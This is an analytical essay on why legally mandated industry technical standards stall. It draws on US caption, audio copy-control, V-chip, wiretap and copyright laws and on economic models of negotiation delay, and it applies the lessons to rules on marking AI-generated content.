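# Why legally mandated industry technical standards stall, and what that predicts for AI provenance rules

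## How a law hands a technical rule to industry

Some laws require a technical safeguard but leave the companies concerned to agree on its specification. The legislature states only the goal, such as making television usable for deaf viewers or helping copyright owners find copies of their work online. Lawmakers have now used this method for artificial intelligence, chiefly in rules about marking the images, video and sound that AI systems generate. Under earlier laws of this kind, some industries produced a specification on time and built it into their products, while others never agreed on one.

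In 1998 the U.S. Congress shielded online services from damages for copyright infringement by their users. One condition was that a service accommodate any "standard technical measure", a tool for identifying or protecting works that copyright owners and online services had agreed on in an open process. Congress urged both sides to start talking promptly. Twenty-four years later, the U.S. Copyright Office (2022) repeated to two senators its earlier finding that "not a single technology" had qualified, and said it had found "deep disagreement" about what to do next.

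The U.S. Congress passed the other law, the *Television Decoder Circuitry Act of 1990*, eight years earlier. It required televisions with screens of 13 inches or more to be able to display closed captions, the on-screen text that a viewer can switch on. The requirement applied to sets made in or imported into the United States from 1 July 1993, and it took effect on time. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that week that new sets had to have built-in decoders; until then, viewers had needed special decoders costing $180 to $200.

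An obvious difference is that the caption specification already existed in 1990, so Congress only had to cite it. The caption law also set a deadline and gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates broadcasting, 180 days to write rules. The copyright law had no deadline and no agency to step in, and it required agreement from the companies that would have to accommodate the resulting standard. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

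### Standards, standards bodies and consensus

A technical standard is a written specification that lets products from different makers work, or be tested, in the same way. It can prescribe a design or only a result. In *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), the White House's Office of Management and Budget tells US agencies to prefer standards that state the required result, where feasible, because these give makers the most freedom in how to achieve it. But makers of products that exchange information must also agree on some details of design. For example, a television cannot show captions unless its maker knows which part of the signal the broadcaster put them in.

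A standards body is an organisation in which companies and experts draft and approve technical standards. In some, the members are countries, each represented by a national body. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and two of the three European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, work this way. Participants join the third, the telecommunications body ETSI, directly, according to a European Parliament summary of the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation.

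Membership rules matter because a standard written by one side of an industry will tend to suit that side. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025) accredits the organisations that write US national standards. By its customary test for balance, no single interest category, such as producers or users, may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority on any other committee. Anyone with a direct and material interest may take part, and appeal if the committee ignores the procedure.

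The 2026 ISO/IEC directives define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on matters of substance from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as sustained. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but the objector has no veto. The national bodies then vote on the draft. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, leaving out abstentions and any "no" without technical comments. For example, if thirty participating members cast votes that count and nobody else does, the draft can pass with seven votes against but not eight.

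ISO and IEC give a project 36 months to reach its final approval stage, with one possible extension of up to a year, before they cancel it. A law that takes effect two years after it passes may therefore do so before its standard is ready, even if nobody obstructs the work.

In 1998, Congress adopted the term "consensus" without the voting rules that standards bodies use to determine it. Commenters told the Copyright Office it was unclear whether "broad consensus" meant a simple majority, a larger majority or unanimity. The Office recommended an amendment clarifying that substantial agreement is enough.

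One company's product can also become so common that people call it a standard. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-119 Revised* (1998) lists company standards and "de facto" standards separately from consensus standards. The owner of a product controls it and can change it, keep it in-house or license it only to favoured customers, whereas standards bodies often require patent holders to license whatever the standard needs on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. This matters in copyright, where many commenters complained to the Copyright Office that online services struck deals with large rightsholders over their in-house tools and shut out individual creators. Under the 2016 circular, agencies that find no suitable consensus standard should consider other widely used standards, which can include de facto ones, before they write their own.

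### How a law can refer to a standard

Legislators have at least six ways of connecting a law to a standard, and they can combine them.

- They can name an existing document. The caption law cites a Public Broadcasting System engineering report from May 1980, as amended by a decoder specification of 1985.
- They can make an agreed standard a condition of immunity, as Congress did for online services in 1998.
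- They can attach a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that a product meeting a particular standard also meets the law. The EU does this with harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests and then cites in the Official Journal.
- They can refer to whatever the market has taken up. The California Legislature, in *California AB 853*, requires large online platforms to detect data about a file's origin if that data complies with "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". The duty starts on 1 January 2027.
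- They can tell agencies to adopt what industry agrees, as a US law of 1995 does for the whole federal government.
- They can hold a fallback in reserve, so that somebody else writes the rule if industry does not. The SMART Copyright Act, a bill proposed in 2022, would have let the Librarian of Congress develop standard technical measures through rulemaking. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, called it "a promising framework" despite flaws in the drafting.

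In practice, these designs differ in how they affect each party while no standard exists. A law that names an existing document avoids the wait for a standard, though the document can go out of date. Under a presumption of conformity, the manufacturer must still meet the legal requirement but loses a convenient way to prove compliance and has to find another. Under the 1998 immunity condition, the online service loses nothing, because it has no standard to accommodate. California's wording is close to the copyright law's. It works as a trigger clause, so the duty has no content until a specification exists, and it leaves room for argument over how much use counts as wide adoption.

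With a fallback, all companies have to weigh a negotiated standard against an official one. A fallback also has drawbacks, and the Copyright Office declined to recommend a government process for designating technical measures, saying it was not clear that one would be effective or would avoid unintended problems.

### Why legislators delegate

The most obvious reason to delegate a technical rule to industry is that industry engineers know more than the legislature's staff. Delegation also saves the government the cost of writing specifications. Both reasons appear among the goals of Circular A-119, and the U.S. Congress made the policy law in the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* (1996). Under section 12(d), all federal agencies must use technical standards that voluntary consensus bodies have developed or adopted. The Department of Energy describes this as a change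 from "a developer of internal standards to a customer of external standards".

The duty to use consensus standards has a broad exception. An agency may use something else if a consensus standard would conflict with the law or be "otherwise impractical", but its head must explain the choice to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB interprets "impractical" to include standards that are ineffective or more burdensome than another standard. If no suitable consensus standard exists, the agency may develop its own or ask a standards body to start work. However, an agency can only adopt a consensus standard that already exists, and the Act does not oblige any company to produce one.

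Laws also leave technical rules to industry because technology changes quickly. Amazon, Google and others warned the Copyright Office that a government-imposed technology would soon be obsolete. The caption law partly supports their argument: the FCC, in *Closed Captioning Requirements for Digital Television Receivers* (2000), had to adopt new technical standards because digital television had arrived. But Congress had foreseen the difficulty and told the FCC to keep captions available as video technology developed, so the law still worked when the original specification became outdated. The same argument can also be used to delay imposing any duty. When California was considering AB 853 in 2025, TechNet (2025), a technology industry group leading a coalition against the bill, objected that industry-led standards for marking content were still under development and that "rigid mandates" could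 undermine the work. That may have been true, but the same objection could be made about most technologies at most times.

Trade rules also discourage governments from writing their own technical specifications. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to use relevant international standards that exist or will soon exist as a basis for their technical regulations, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A country that writes its own specification for a product sold worldwide may therefore have to justify it. US law separately forbids federal agencies to engage in standards work that creates unnecessary obstacles to foreign commerce.

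European member states first tried to remove trade barriers by agreeing on detailed technical law for each product. In March 1985 the British trade minister Paul Channon told Parliament that progress had been "disappointingly slow", as Hansard (1985) records. The Council of the European Communities then decided, in its *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985), that legislation would state only the "essential requirements" that a product must meet, mainly for safety, and standards organisations would write the technical specifications. Those specifications would remain voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product made to them met the essential requirements. Channon later reported that both government and industry had pressed for the change, according to Hansard.

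A manufacturer could still ignore the standard but then had to prove compliance another way, for instance through an independent testing body. The resolution also called for legislators to word the essential requirements precisely enough for certification bodies to apply them "in the absence of standards". The Council thus planned for the possibility that the standards organisations would be late. Member states kept the power to withdraw a dangerous product even if it met the standard, and to challenge the standard itself.

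This makes the New Approach a stronger form of delegation than the American Act of 1995, at least on paper. The American duty falls on agencies and depends on a standard already existing, whereas the European one binds manufacturers from the day the law applies, which gives them a reason to want the standard finished. How well this works depends on whether the essential requirement is clear enough to apply without a standard, which is easier to achieve for a mechanical hazard than for a new kind of software.

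### Signed metadata, watermarks and detectors

Rules on AI-generated content rely mainly on two kinds of mark. Signed metadata is information about a file's origin, attached to the file with a cryptographic signature that lets software check whether anyone has altered the information. A watermark is a hidden signal placed in the content itself, for example in the pixels of an image. A detector is a tool that checks content for a particular mark.

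California's rules show why only some duties need a common standard. The state defines "provenance data" to include information embedded in the content as well as in its metadata. Under the *California AI Transparency Act*, which took effect on 2 August 2026 after a delay, a large provider of generative AI must supply a tool that lets people check whether that provider's own system created or altered a file. Each company can meet this duty alone, with a private mark and a private detector. But a platform that has to recognise marks from many companies depends on those companies using formats that its software can read.

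### Agreed, deployed, effective

A standard can fail at three points. Companies may not agree on one, they may agree but not build it into products people use, or they may build it in without achieving what the legislature wanted.

Captions reached these points years apart. The specification was available by 1980, yet in 1990 a viewer still had to buy a decoder and connect it to the television. The Act required new sets to have the circuitry built in. Its stated purpose was broader, to give equal access to television to deaf and hearing-impaired people, whom Congress numbered at more than 24 million. A decoder can only display captions that somebody has written, and Congress expected that a larger audience would encourage broadcasters to caption more programmes.

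In copyright, companies deployed tools without an agreed standard. Technology companies offer "fingerprinting" tools, which compare uploaded files with a database of protected works. A few commenters told the Copyright Office that these tools already qualified as standard technical measures, but most thought that nothing did. A count of agreed standards would therefore wrongly suggest that the technology had made no progress, but the 1998 law shouldn't get credit for the tools in use, because companies developed them outside it.

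Even when the industry has agreed on a standard for marking AI content and uses it widely, viewers can be left without any information about where an image came from. A generator may attach signed metadata that a platform then removes when a user uploads the file. Senate amendments to California's AB 853 addressed this risk with a ban on such removal "to the extent feasible", according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

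## Why companies that must agree on a standard may not

At least four explanations are possible when a law depends on an agreed standard and none appears. They call for different remedies, so it helps to set out beforehand what each would predict.

A company that must bear the cost of a standard once it exists may gain by withholding agreement. If so, we would expect talks to stall where their failure would leave the company with no obligation, and to speed up soon after someone credibly threatens to impose a rule, even if the technology has not changed. We would also expect the company to be slow to propose a workable standard itself.

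Companies may fail to agree because the technology isn't ready. If so, threatening to have an agency write the standard should make little difference, because the agency would also struggle to write a workable rule and would probably postpone its deadline. No company would have a working product, including those that want a standard. Once such products exist, companies should agree without any change in the law.

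The companies' needs may differ too much for one standard to suit them all. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) gives the example of digital image formats, where JPEG, GIF, TIFF and others coexist because they strike different balances between image quality and compression. If needs differ in this way, we would expect several standards rather than none, each in regular use within its own group. We would also expect companies that stand to gain from a standard to object to the proposals as much as those that would pay for it.

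Finally, private deals may have removed the demand for a standard. A company that badly wants a safeguard can sometimes get it by contract, and then has little reason to spend years on a committee. The signs would be a technology in wide use without a standard, large beneficiaries who have stopped pressing for one, and complaints mainly from people too small to get a deal.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and the companies' own statements will not establish which ones apply. A company that would rather have no standard has a good reason to call the technology immature, and may sincerely believe it. The technology it has built or bought for its own use is better evidence.

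### When refusing costs nothing

Economists have studied the incentive to withhold agreement in pollution policy, where governments often ask firms to cut emissions voluntarily and threaten legislation if they do not. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator that negotiates with a polluting firm in this position. The core of the argument is a short formula. Let c be the cost to the firm of the voluntary measure, d the cost of the rule that government might impose instead, and p the probability that it does so. Refusing costs the firm p × d on average, so it accepts if

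c ≤ p × d.

Suppose the voluntary measure would cost a firm 10 and the rule would cost it 30. The firm will accept the voluntary measure if the chance of a rule is above one in three. If the chance is 0.2, refusing costs 6 on average, so the firm refuses. If the chance is 0.5, refusing costs 15 on average, so it accepts.

The cost c is net of anything the firm gains from the measure. A firm doesn't need to be threatened into adopting a standard that earns it more than it costs. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) starts from a firm that has already taken every step that pays for itself, for example by attracting customers.

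Suppose that no agreement means no duty, and that government is unlikely to impose one later. Then p is close to zero, and so is p × d. The firm refuses almost any measure that has a cost, however much it would benefit everybody else. If p is 0.01, the firm in the example would reject anything that cost more than 0.3. This is roughly the position of an online service under the 1998 copyright law. Such a company can attend every meeting and raise sensible objections without ever agreeing, and it need not say no or act in bad faith.

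The legislature largely chooses p and d when it drafts the law. A fallback raises p. A harsher law would end a company's immunity on a fixed date unless a standard existed by then, which would set p at 1 and make d the value of the immunity. But penalizing only one side for failure can give the other side a reason to stall. Copyright owners, for example, might prefer suing online services to agreeing on a tool with them.

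A weak threat of legislation can also produce a weak standard instead of none. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) found that with a single firm, some mutually beneficial agreement always exists, but the amount of pollution it removes depends on the probability of legislation. In the example, a firm facing a probability of 0.2 would still accept a measure that cost 6 or less. To judge whether the threat was strong enough, one therefore has to check how much the standard requires, as well as whether companies agreed on one.

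Companies can influence p, which the formula treats as fixed. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models the threat of legislation as the outcome of a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby. A company can therefore spend money to make a rule less likely instead of to meet the goal.

It can also do part of the job on its own terms. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, when a firm acts unilaterally, the regulator has less to gain from legislation, so it puts less effort into getting a law passed and p falls. Suppose the firm in the example first spends 4 on its own tool, and this lowers the probability of a rule from 0.5 to 0.2. If it then refuses the agreed measure, it has a 20% chance of paying 30 in total and an 80% chance of paying only the 4, for an average of 9.2. That is less than 10, so the firm now refuses a measure it would have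 accepted before. In the model, the regulator and the firm still reach some agreement, but society ends up worse off than if the firm had done nothing beforehand. Private tools can therefore hold back a standard both by satisfying the people who wanted it and by reassuring the legislature.

A threat to regulate a whole industry also gives each firm a reason to let the others avert the regulation. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson's *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* is more hopeful. In its model, some firms still take part while others free-ride, and the industry as a whole prefers this to a tax on emissions. Partial participation may be enough for a pollution regulator, who cares about total emissions, but it is not enough under a law that requires broad consensus, because the firms that stay away may be the ones whose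 agreement matters.

Research on pollution policy offers some support for the theory. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who argue that voluntary approaches are most likely to work under a strong regulatory threat. A Boston College research brief, *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation*, reports that voluntary commitments did little to reduce emissions while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. However, companies that need a technical standard must agree on a common design with their competitors, which a factory doesn't have to do to cut its emissions.

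### Holding out for one's own design

Companies that all want a common standard can still delay it, because each wants its own design chosen. The winner avoids the cost of redesigning its products, and it may have a head start in the market or patents to license. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared a committee with a market in which one company commits to a design and hopes the rest will follow. In their model, the committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and it does better overall even after accounting for the value of speed.

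Delay in a committee resembles a war of attrition, a contest in which continuing hurts both sides and the first to give up loses. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2009, journal version 2012), Farrell and Simcoe asked whether this delay does any good. Their model has two backers, each with a proposal whose quality only that backer knows. Both would rather have either standard than none, but neither earns anything until one gives in. The loser then receives a share L of the winning proposal's value, and the winner receives a larger share W.

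The model assumes that the two companies can neither compromise nor pay each other. This is a simplification, since committees often do compromise, but standards bodies have reasons to discourage payments. Competitors who pay each other to agree may break antitrust law, and a firm might submit a poor proposal just to be paid to withdraw it.

Each backer keeps weighing the benefits of having a standard sooner against the chance that, if it waits a little longer, its rival will concede and leave it with the winner's share instead of the loser's. A backer with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer. The backer of the weaker proposal therefore gives in first, and the committee adopts the better one. This is the main argument for tolerating slow consensus. Asking the backers how good their proposals are would not work, because each has a reason to exaggerate.

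The length of the wait depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser. Farrell and Simcoe call this vested interest and define it as v = (W − L) / L. In equilibrium, a backer whose proposal has quality q concedes at time

t(q) = (v / r) × [ln μ − ln K(q)].

Here r is the rate at which the backers discount future income, μ is the average quality of proposals, and K(q) is the part of that average from proposals of quality q or better. Suppose the winner's share is 20% larger than the loser's, the discount rate is 5% a year, and all qualities between 0 and 1 are equally likely. If the weaker proposal has quality 0.5, the dispute lasts about 14 months. If it has quality 0.9, the dispute lasts more than six and a half years, even though the stronger proposal can be only slightly better. Halving the vested interest halves both durations.

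A war of attrition is most wasteful when both proposals are good. It may also select the worse proposal. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, only quality makes a backer more patient, but they acknowledge that small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard. In that case, waiting would favour the large firms' proposals.

One remedy is to have a neutral party break the deadlock. When vested interests are strong, even a party that knows nothing about the proposals and tosses a coin can improve on letting the fight continue, ideally after allowing some time for weak proposals to drop out. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that a government agency could play this role by committing to choose by a certain date but accepting any industry agreement reached before then. A deadline with nobody to decide afterwards is much less useful, because if missing it only means there is no standard, the backers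 can start again.

The analysis above applies only when both sides lose by waiting, which is also why wars of attrition tend to end. A company that must agree on a standard but would rather have none saves money each month without one, so it can hold out indefinitely. An observer can often tell which is happening by looking at the proposals. A war of attrition needs at least two serious proposals, each with a committed backer, while a company that wants no standard doesn't need to submit any.

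The model also assumes that each company gains more from a common standard than from going its own way. This is false where companies' needs differ enough, and a neutral party who chose one standard for all of them would then make matters worse. Companies may do better with a partial standard covering only the points they agree on, or with converters, which let one system read another's format. Farrell and Simcoe explain in their survey that companies using converters need not agree on a common design in advance, since each can publish its own specification and let others build to it. But a company that wants to keep its system closed can refuse to publish, so converters do not remove the obliged party's incentive to withhold cooperation.

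### How much conflict slows a committee

Timothy Simcoe, co-author of the war-of-attrition paper, also measured the delay in practice. His *Standard Setting Committees* (2010; journal version 2012) uses the public archives of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards the internet runs on. An IETF committee approves a proposal when its chair judges that it has "rough consensus", with support from well over half of the active participants. The data cover 2,601 proposals submitted between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once.

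During those years the internet changed from a research network into a business. Simcoe tracked this change with a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of email domains on a committee's mailing list that belonged to .com or .net organisations in the year before a proposal arrived. Simcoe's reasoning was that companies have more to win or lose from a standard than academics do.

A committee full of companies might also be slow because its technical problems are harder. To separate the two causes, Simcoe compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes for information or experiment but does not endorse as standards. These documents go through the same publication process, often in the same committees, but nobody has to comply with them, so companies have little reason to block them. If technical difficulty alone explained the delay, both kinds of document should have had similar delays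 as commercial participation rose.

Each additional percentage point of commercial participation added about 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the comparison group. Other versions of the analysis gave between 5.4 and 12.3 days. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight months of extra delay for a typical standard. The average standard took 774 days, a little over two years.

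Conflict explains only part of the slowdown, perhaps the smaller part, so a late standard is not necessarily a sign of obstruction. The time needed for a standard grew by 49 days a year, while the time needed for an unendorsed document grew by 31. On this simple comparison, more than half of the trend came from something that affected both, such as more complex technology or a crowded review process.

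The estimate depends on the assumption that companies do not fight over unendorsed documents. But some of these documents began as disputed standards. One went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard before the IETF published it for information only. Correcting for this kind of switching produced the highest but least precise estimate, 12.3 days. The ratio is also only a proxy for conflict. A second proxy, based on the patents of the firms with proposals before a committee, had no clear effect in the same comparison. Simcoe does not treat all delay as waste, since a technology can improve while a committee argues about it.

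A bigger limitation for legally mandated standards is that IETF standards are voluntary. Participants did not face a new legal duty as soon as they agreed, so the study is much better evidence about fights between rival designs than about refusal to have any standard at all. A company that could veto a standard it would be legally required to follow would probably cause longer delays than those in the study.

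The effect of commercial participation was largest in committees working on applications and on the transport of data between them, where companies were bringing out new products. It was smaller for the internet's lower-level protocols, many of which existed before the commercial boom. This suggests starting work on a standard early, before companies commit to rival designs. But Farrell and Simcoe point out that companies have little incentive to contribute technology before they see a commercial opportunity, so early standards rely heavily on universities and government laboratories. If a legislature waits until the technology has proved itself, companies will usually already have products to defend.

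## 1990–2000: Captions, copy limits, the V-chip and wiretap standards

During the 1990s Congress passed four laws that required a technical safeguard in televisions, audio recorders or telephone networks, and all four led to a standard. For captions and copy limits, Congress used formats that already existed. For television ratings and wiretaps, it let industry try first and allowed the FCC to act if industry produced no standard or an inadequate one. The four safeguards differed much more in who used them.

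### Captions

Closed captions travelled on line 21 of the analogue television signal, one of the lines that carry no visible picture. CBS had backed a rival teletext system and did not begin sending line 21 captions until 1984, according to Gallaudet University's *Closed Captioning*. By the time Congress acted in 1990, that rivalry was over and television makers had one format to build for.

The duty also placed a fairly light burden on manufacturers. It covered all but the smallest new sets, so no maker could undercut the others by leaving out the decoder, and shops could keep selling sets made before the 1993 deadline. When a manufacturers' association later asked for partial relief from the decoder rules, the FCC (1995) granted it. For digital sets, the FCC (2000) gave makers until 1 July 2002 to include decoders.

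The 1990 law let broadcasters decide whether to caption their programmes, but in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 Congress told the FCC to set a schedule for captioning. This suggests that the larger audience Congress had counted on was not enough to persuade broadcasters, although decoders had been compulsory for less than three years and many households presumably still had an older set. Even with a finished standard and full compliance by television makers, Congress needed another law, aimed at different companies, to get the captions themselves.

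### Copy limits

Digital tape recorders alarmed record companies because digital copies, unlike those on ordinary cassettes, don't lose quality, even when they are copies of copies. In 1989 record companies and electronics makers agreed on a compromise, the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS), which Congress made compulsory in the *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992*.

Under SCMS, digital audio carries information about whether anyone asserts copyright in the recording and whether it is an original or a copy. When someone tapes a copyrighted CD on a digital recorder, the recorder detects an original, makes the copy and marks it as a copy. Another recorder will detect that mark and will not record from the tape. Recordings without a copyright claim can be copied from copy to copy indefinitely. The system also puts no limit on first copies, so the owner of the CD could make a hundred tapes straight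 from the disc.

*Incorporation of copying controls*, in the U.S. Code (2015), prohibits importing, making or distributing a digital audio recorder without SCMS or a system that does the same job. The Act took effect on the day it became law, 28 October 1992. Congress didn't need a fallback because it was ratifying a bargain. The music industry got a royalty on recorders and blank media, while electronics makers and home users got protection from certain infringement suits. In the threat formula, the makers' net cost was low and perhaps negative, so they had a reason to accept the standard without a threat.

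The bargain covered a device only if its maker had designed or marketed its recording function mainly for making private audio copies, which excluded general-purpose computers. By the late 1990s, people could use a computer to copy a CD to a hard disk as MP3 files, which generally carried no copy-status information, and then duplicate the files as often as they liked.

Record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early portable MP3 player. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the Rio either, because it took its music from a computer's hard disk. The court accepted that this left a large loophole but thought Congress had designed the Act that way. Makers of tape and MiniDisc recorders kept complying, while listeners who wanted unrestricted copies used other equipment. Unlike the caption law, the 1992 Act let no agency extend its requirement to a new kind of device.

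### Television ratings and the V-chip

Congress wanted parents to be able to block programmes by rating. That required a circuit in the television, which became known as the V-chip, and ratings, which television did not yet have in February 1996. Section 551 of the Telecommunications Act, reprinted in the FCC's *Excerpts from V-Chip Legislation*, dealt with the circuit and the ratings separately.

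Television makers had to include a blocking feature in sets of 13 inches or more, starting on a date the FCC would choose, at least two years away. Industry would write the blocking specifications under FCC supervision, and the ratings would be transmitted on line 21, like captions. Broadcasters and other distributors had one year to establish voluntary ratings that the FCC found acceptable and to agree to transmit them. If they failed, the FCC would appoint an advisory committee of parents, broadcasters, producers and others, wait up to a year for its report, and then prescribe a rating system based on its advice.

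This fallback gave the FCC limited powers. It could have issued "guidelines and recommended procedures" for rating programmes and made distributors transmit the rating of any programme that had one, but section 551 did not expressly allow it to make networks rate their programmes.

Many television executives opposed the V-chip because they feared smaller audiences and lower advertising revenue, and they questioned whether the law was constitutional. But they met President Clinton on 29 February 1996, three weeks after the law took effect, and agreed to write the ratings. The Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011) attributes their decision to political pressure. The legal fallback was therefore only part of the pressure on them, and perhaps not the larger part.

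On 19 December 1996 a group under Jack Valenti, the head of the film industry's trade association, proposed six ratings based only on age. They appeared on screens in January 1997, about a month before the deadline. Members of Congress and groups such as the National Parent-Teacher Association objected that parents could not tell whether a programme was rated for violence, sex or language. On 10 July 1997 most of the industry agreed to add letters for each of these and for suggestive dialogue, though NBC and Black Entertainment Television kept the original ratings.

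The FCC (1998) accepted the revised system on 12 March 1998 and set the technical rules for blocking. The law's requirement that ratings be *acceptable* probably helped the critics. If Congress had required only an agreement, the networks would have met their deadline with the weaker version and had less reason to revise it.

From 1 January 2000, all new televisions of the required size had V-chips, and ratings had already been on screen for three years. Few parents used the chip. In surveys by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organisation, 7% of all parents said they used it in 2001, and 15% said so in a later survey, apparently from 2004. According to the Congressional Research Service, that 15% amounted to 42% of the parents who knew they had a V-chip, which implies that only about 36% of all parents knew they had one.

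Some of the shortfall arose because families keep televisions for years. But many parents also misunderstood the ratings. Only 28% of those with children aged two to six knew that "TV-Y7" meant a programme for children of seven and over, and 13% thought it meant the opposite. For "FV", 12% knew it meant fantasy violence, while 8% thought it meant "family viewing".

More parents used the ratings than the chip. Half of all parents had used the ratings to guide their children's viewing, which needs no special circuitry. Among parents who had used the V-chip, 61% found it very useful. If the law aimed to give parents a choice, it did not fail when they chose to block nothing, but parents who didn't know their television had a V-chip never really had that choice. The FCC concluded in 2007 that the V-chip had limited effectiveness in protecting children from violent programmes.

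### Wiretaps

The wiretap law involved a more direct conflict, because the FBI and the companies that had to comply worked on the same standard. Police wanted to keep their ability to tap calls as telephone networks became digital and mobile. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) required carriers to be able to isolate a customer's calls for interception under a court order. They also had to be able to supply "call-identifying information", which covers a call's origin and destination. The deadline was 25 October 1998, four years after the law passed.

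No standard existed, and Congress gave companies good reasons to write one. Under section 107 of the Act, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, a carrier that followed a standard from an industry association or standards body counted as complying with the law. Without a standard, a carrier still had to comply or risk fines of up to $10,000 a day. A government agency "or any other person" could petition the FCC to write the requirements if industry produced no standard or if the petitioner thought the standard deficient. The FCC could extend the deadline by up to two years at a time if compliance was not reasonably achievable with available technology.

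A subcommittee of the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), an accredited standards body, started work on a wiretap standard in early 1995 with law enforcement taking part. In 1996 the FBI gave it a document describing the interface that police wanted. By the spring of 1997 the subcommittee had a final draft and put it to a vote of all participants under ANSI procedures. Law enforcement agencies unanimously opposed the draft and defeated it, according to the FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (1998). Wireless companies regarded such voting as stuffing the ballot box, according to Gregson's *Law Enforcement Kills Wiretap Standard, CALEA Funds on Hold*.

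The TIA then revised the draft, accepting a number of the FBI's suggestions, and held another vote under its own procedures. This time only industry members could vote, because no law enforcement agency belonged to the TIA or to the committee that published the standard with it. They approved the draft unanimously. The two groups published it in December 1997 as J-STD-025, an interim standard valid for three years, without any of the features on the FBI's "punch list" of missing capabilities. The affected parties had not reached consensus, but CALEA required only that an industry association or standards body adopt the standard.

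In March 1998 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group, asked the FCC to remove two features from the standard. One gave police the location of the antenna that a mobile phone used at the start and end of a call. The other covered packet-mode data, in which a message travels as small packets, each containing both an address and some content. The same month, the FBI and the Justice Department asked the FCC to add the nine items on the punch list, such as signals showing who had joined or left a conference call.

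Equipment makers were reluctant to build to a standard that the FCC might change. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006) records that AT&T Wireless, Lucent and Ericsson asked for a two-year extension. In September 1998 the FCC moved the deadline for all carriers to 30 June 2000 because the necessary equipment was not available.

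### The 1999 order and the appeal

In August 1999 the FCC kept the whole industry standard and added six of the nine punch-list items. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1999) explains that the agency refused the other three because CALEA did not require them. Those three would have shown police whether a tap was working or which calling features a suspect had added. Carriers had until 30 September 2001 to provide the six new features and packet-mode data.

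The FCC left the TIA to write the additions into the standard. The TIA published a revised version in May 2000, about nine months after the order. The original had taken nearly three years. The revision was a smaller job, but the difference suggests that the argument over what to include delayed the original more than the engineering did.

Telephone industry associations and privacy groups challenged the order in court. On 15 August 2000 the appeals court upheld the location and packet-mode features but threw out four of the six additions. Tatel (2000), in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, wrote for the court that Congress had given industry "the first crack at developing standards" and that the FCC could change a standard only where it found a deficiency. J-STD-025 defined call-identifying information in terms of telephone numbers, and the FCC had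 added many other kinds of signals without explaining what was wrong with that definition.

The court also objected to how the FCC had handled cost. Five manufacturers expected to earn $916 million from the core standard and $414 million from all nine items on the punch list. By their estimates, the six items that the FCC required came to about $334 million, or 36% on top of the core standard. The FCC had called the extra costs "not so exorbitant" as to rule the features out, but its lawyer could not tell the judges what cost would have been too high.

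Privacy was the other problem, at least for the most expensive feature, which captured every digit a caller pressed after a call connected. Those digits might be another telephone number, a bank account number or a prescription number. The FCC wanted carriers to be able to deliver them under the kind of order police use to collect telephone numbers, which requires much less evidence than a wiretap warrant. The FCC's lawyer told the court that the agency had addressed the privacy questions with "a little bit of hand wringing and worrying".

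The ruling made the fallback harder to use because the FCC had to justify each departure from industry's definitions, which carried legal weight even though the FBI had opposed the draft. The FCC gave its reasons in its *Order on Remand* (2002), which again required all four features and set a deadline of 30 June 2002 for the full six. The appeal therefore changed the timetable and the reasoning but not the list of features.

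### What the wiretap standard achieved

Many carriers missed the 2002 date too. The FBI supported extensions for carriers that gave it a schedule and did not delay work in high-priority areas. Under this programme, 607 carriers applied for extensions to June 2004, and about 400 later applied for extensions to June 2006.

The FBI spent about $450 million, mostly on software licences, but then estimated that carriers had activated wiretap software on only 10 to 20% of wireline switches, which route landline calls. It estimated that they had activated it on 50% of wireless switches installed before 1995 and 90% of newer ones. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General published these estimates in 2006 but could not vouch for them, because carriers had no duty to report. The estimates may also have been out of date, since the office had given the same percentages in a 2004 audit.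 Five wireline carriers told the auditors that they had activated the software on all 1,285 of their newer switches and on 39% of their 4,135 older ones.

The auditors blamed the delay mainly on the slow development of standards and the litigation, but their interviews suggest that money also played a part. Under CALEA, equipment from before 1995 counted as compliant until the government agreed to pay for upgrading it, and several carriers said they were waiting for payment. A dispute over the standard's content does not easily explain why the same carriers had upgraded their newer switches but not most of their older ones.

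The gap on landlines may not have mattered much for investigations. By then, almost 90% of intercepts were on wireless systems, where the software was more widely active and had made taps much faster to start. The auditors advised the FBI to reconsider before spending its remaining $45 million on landlines.

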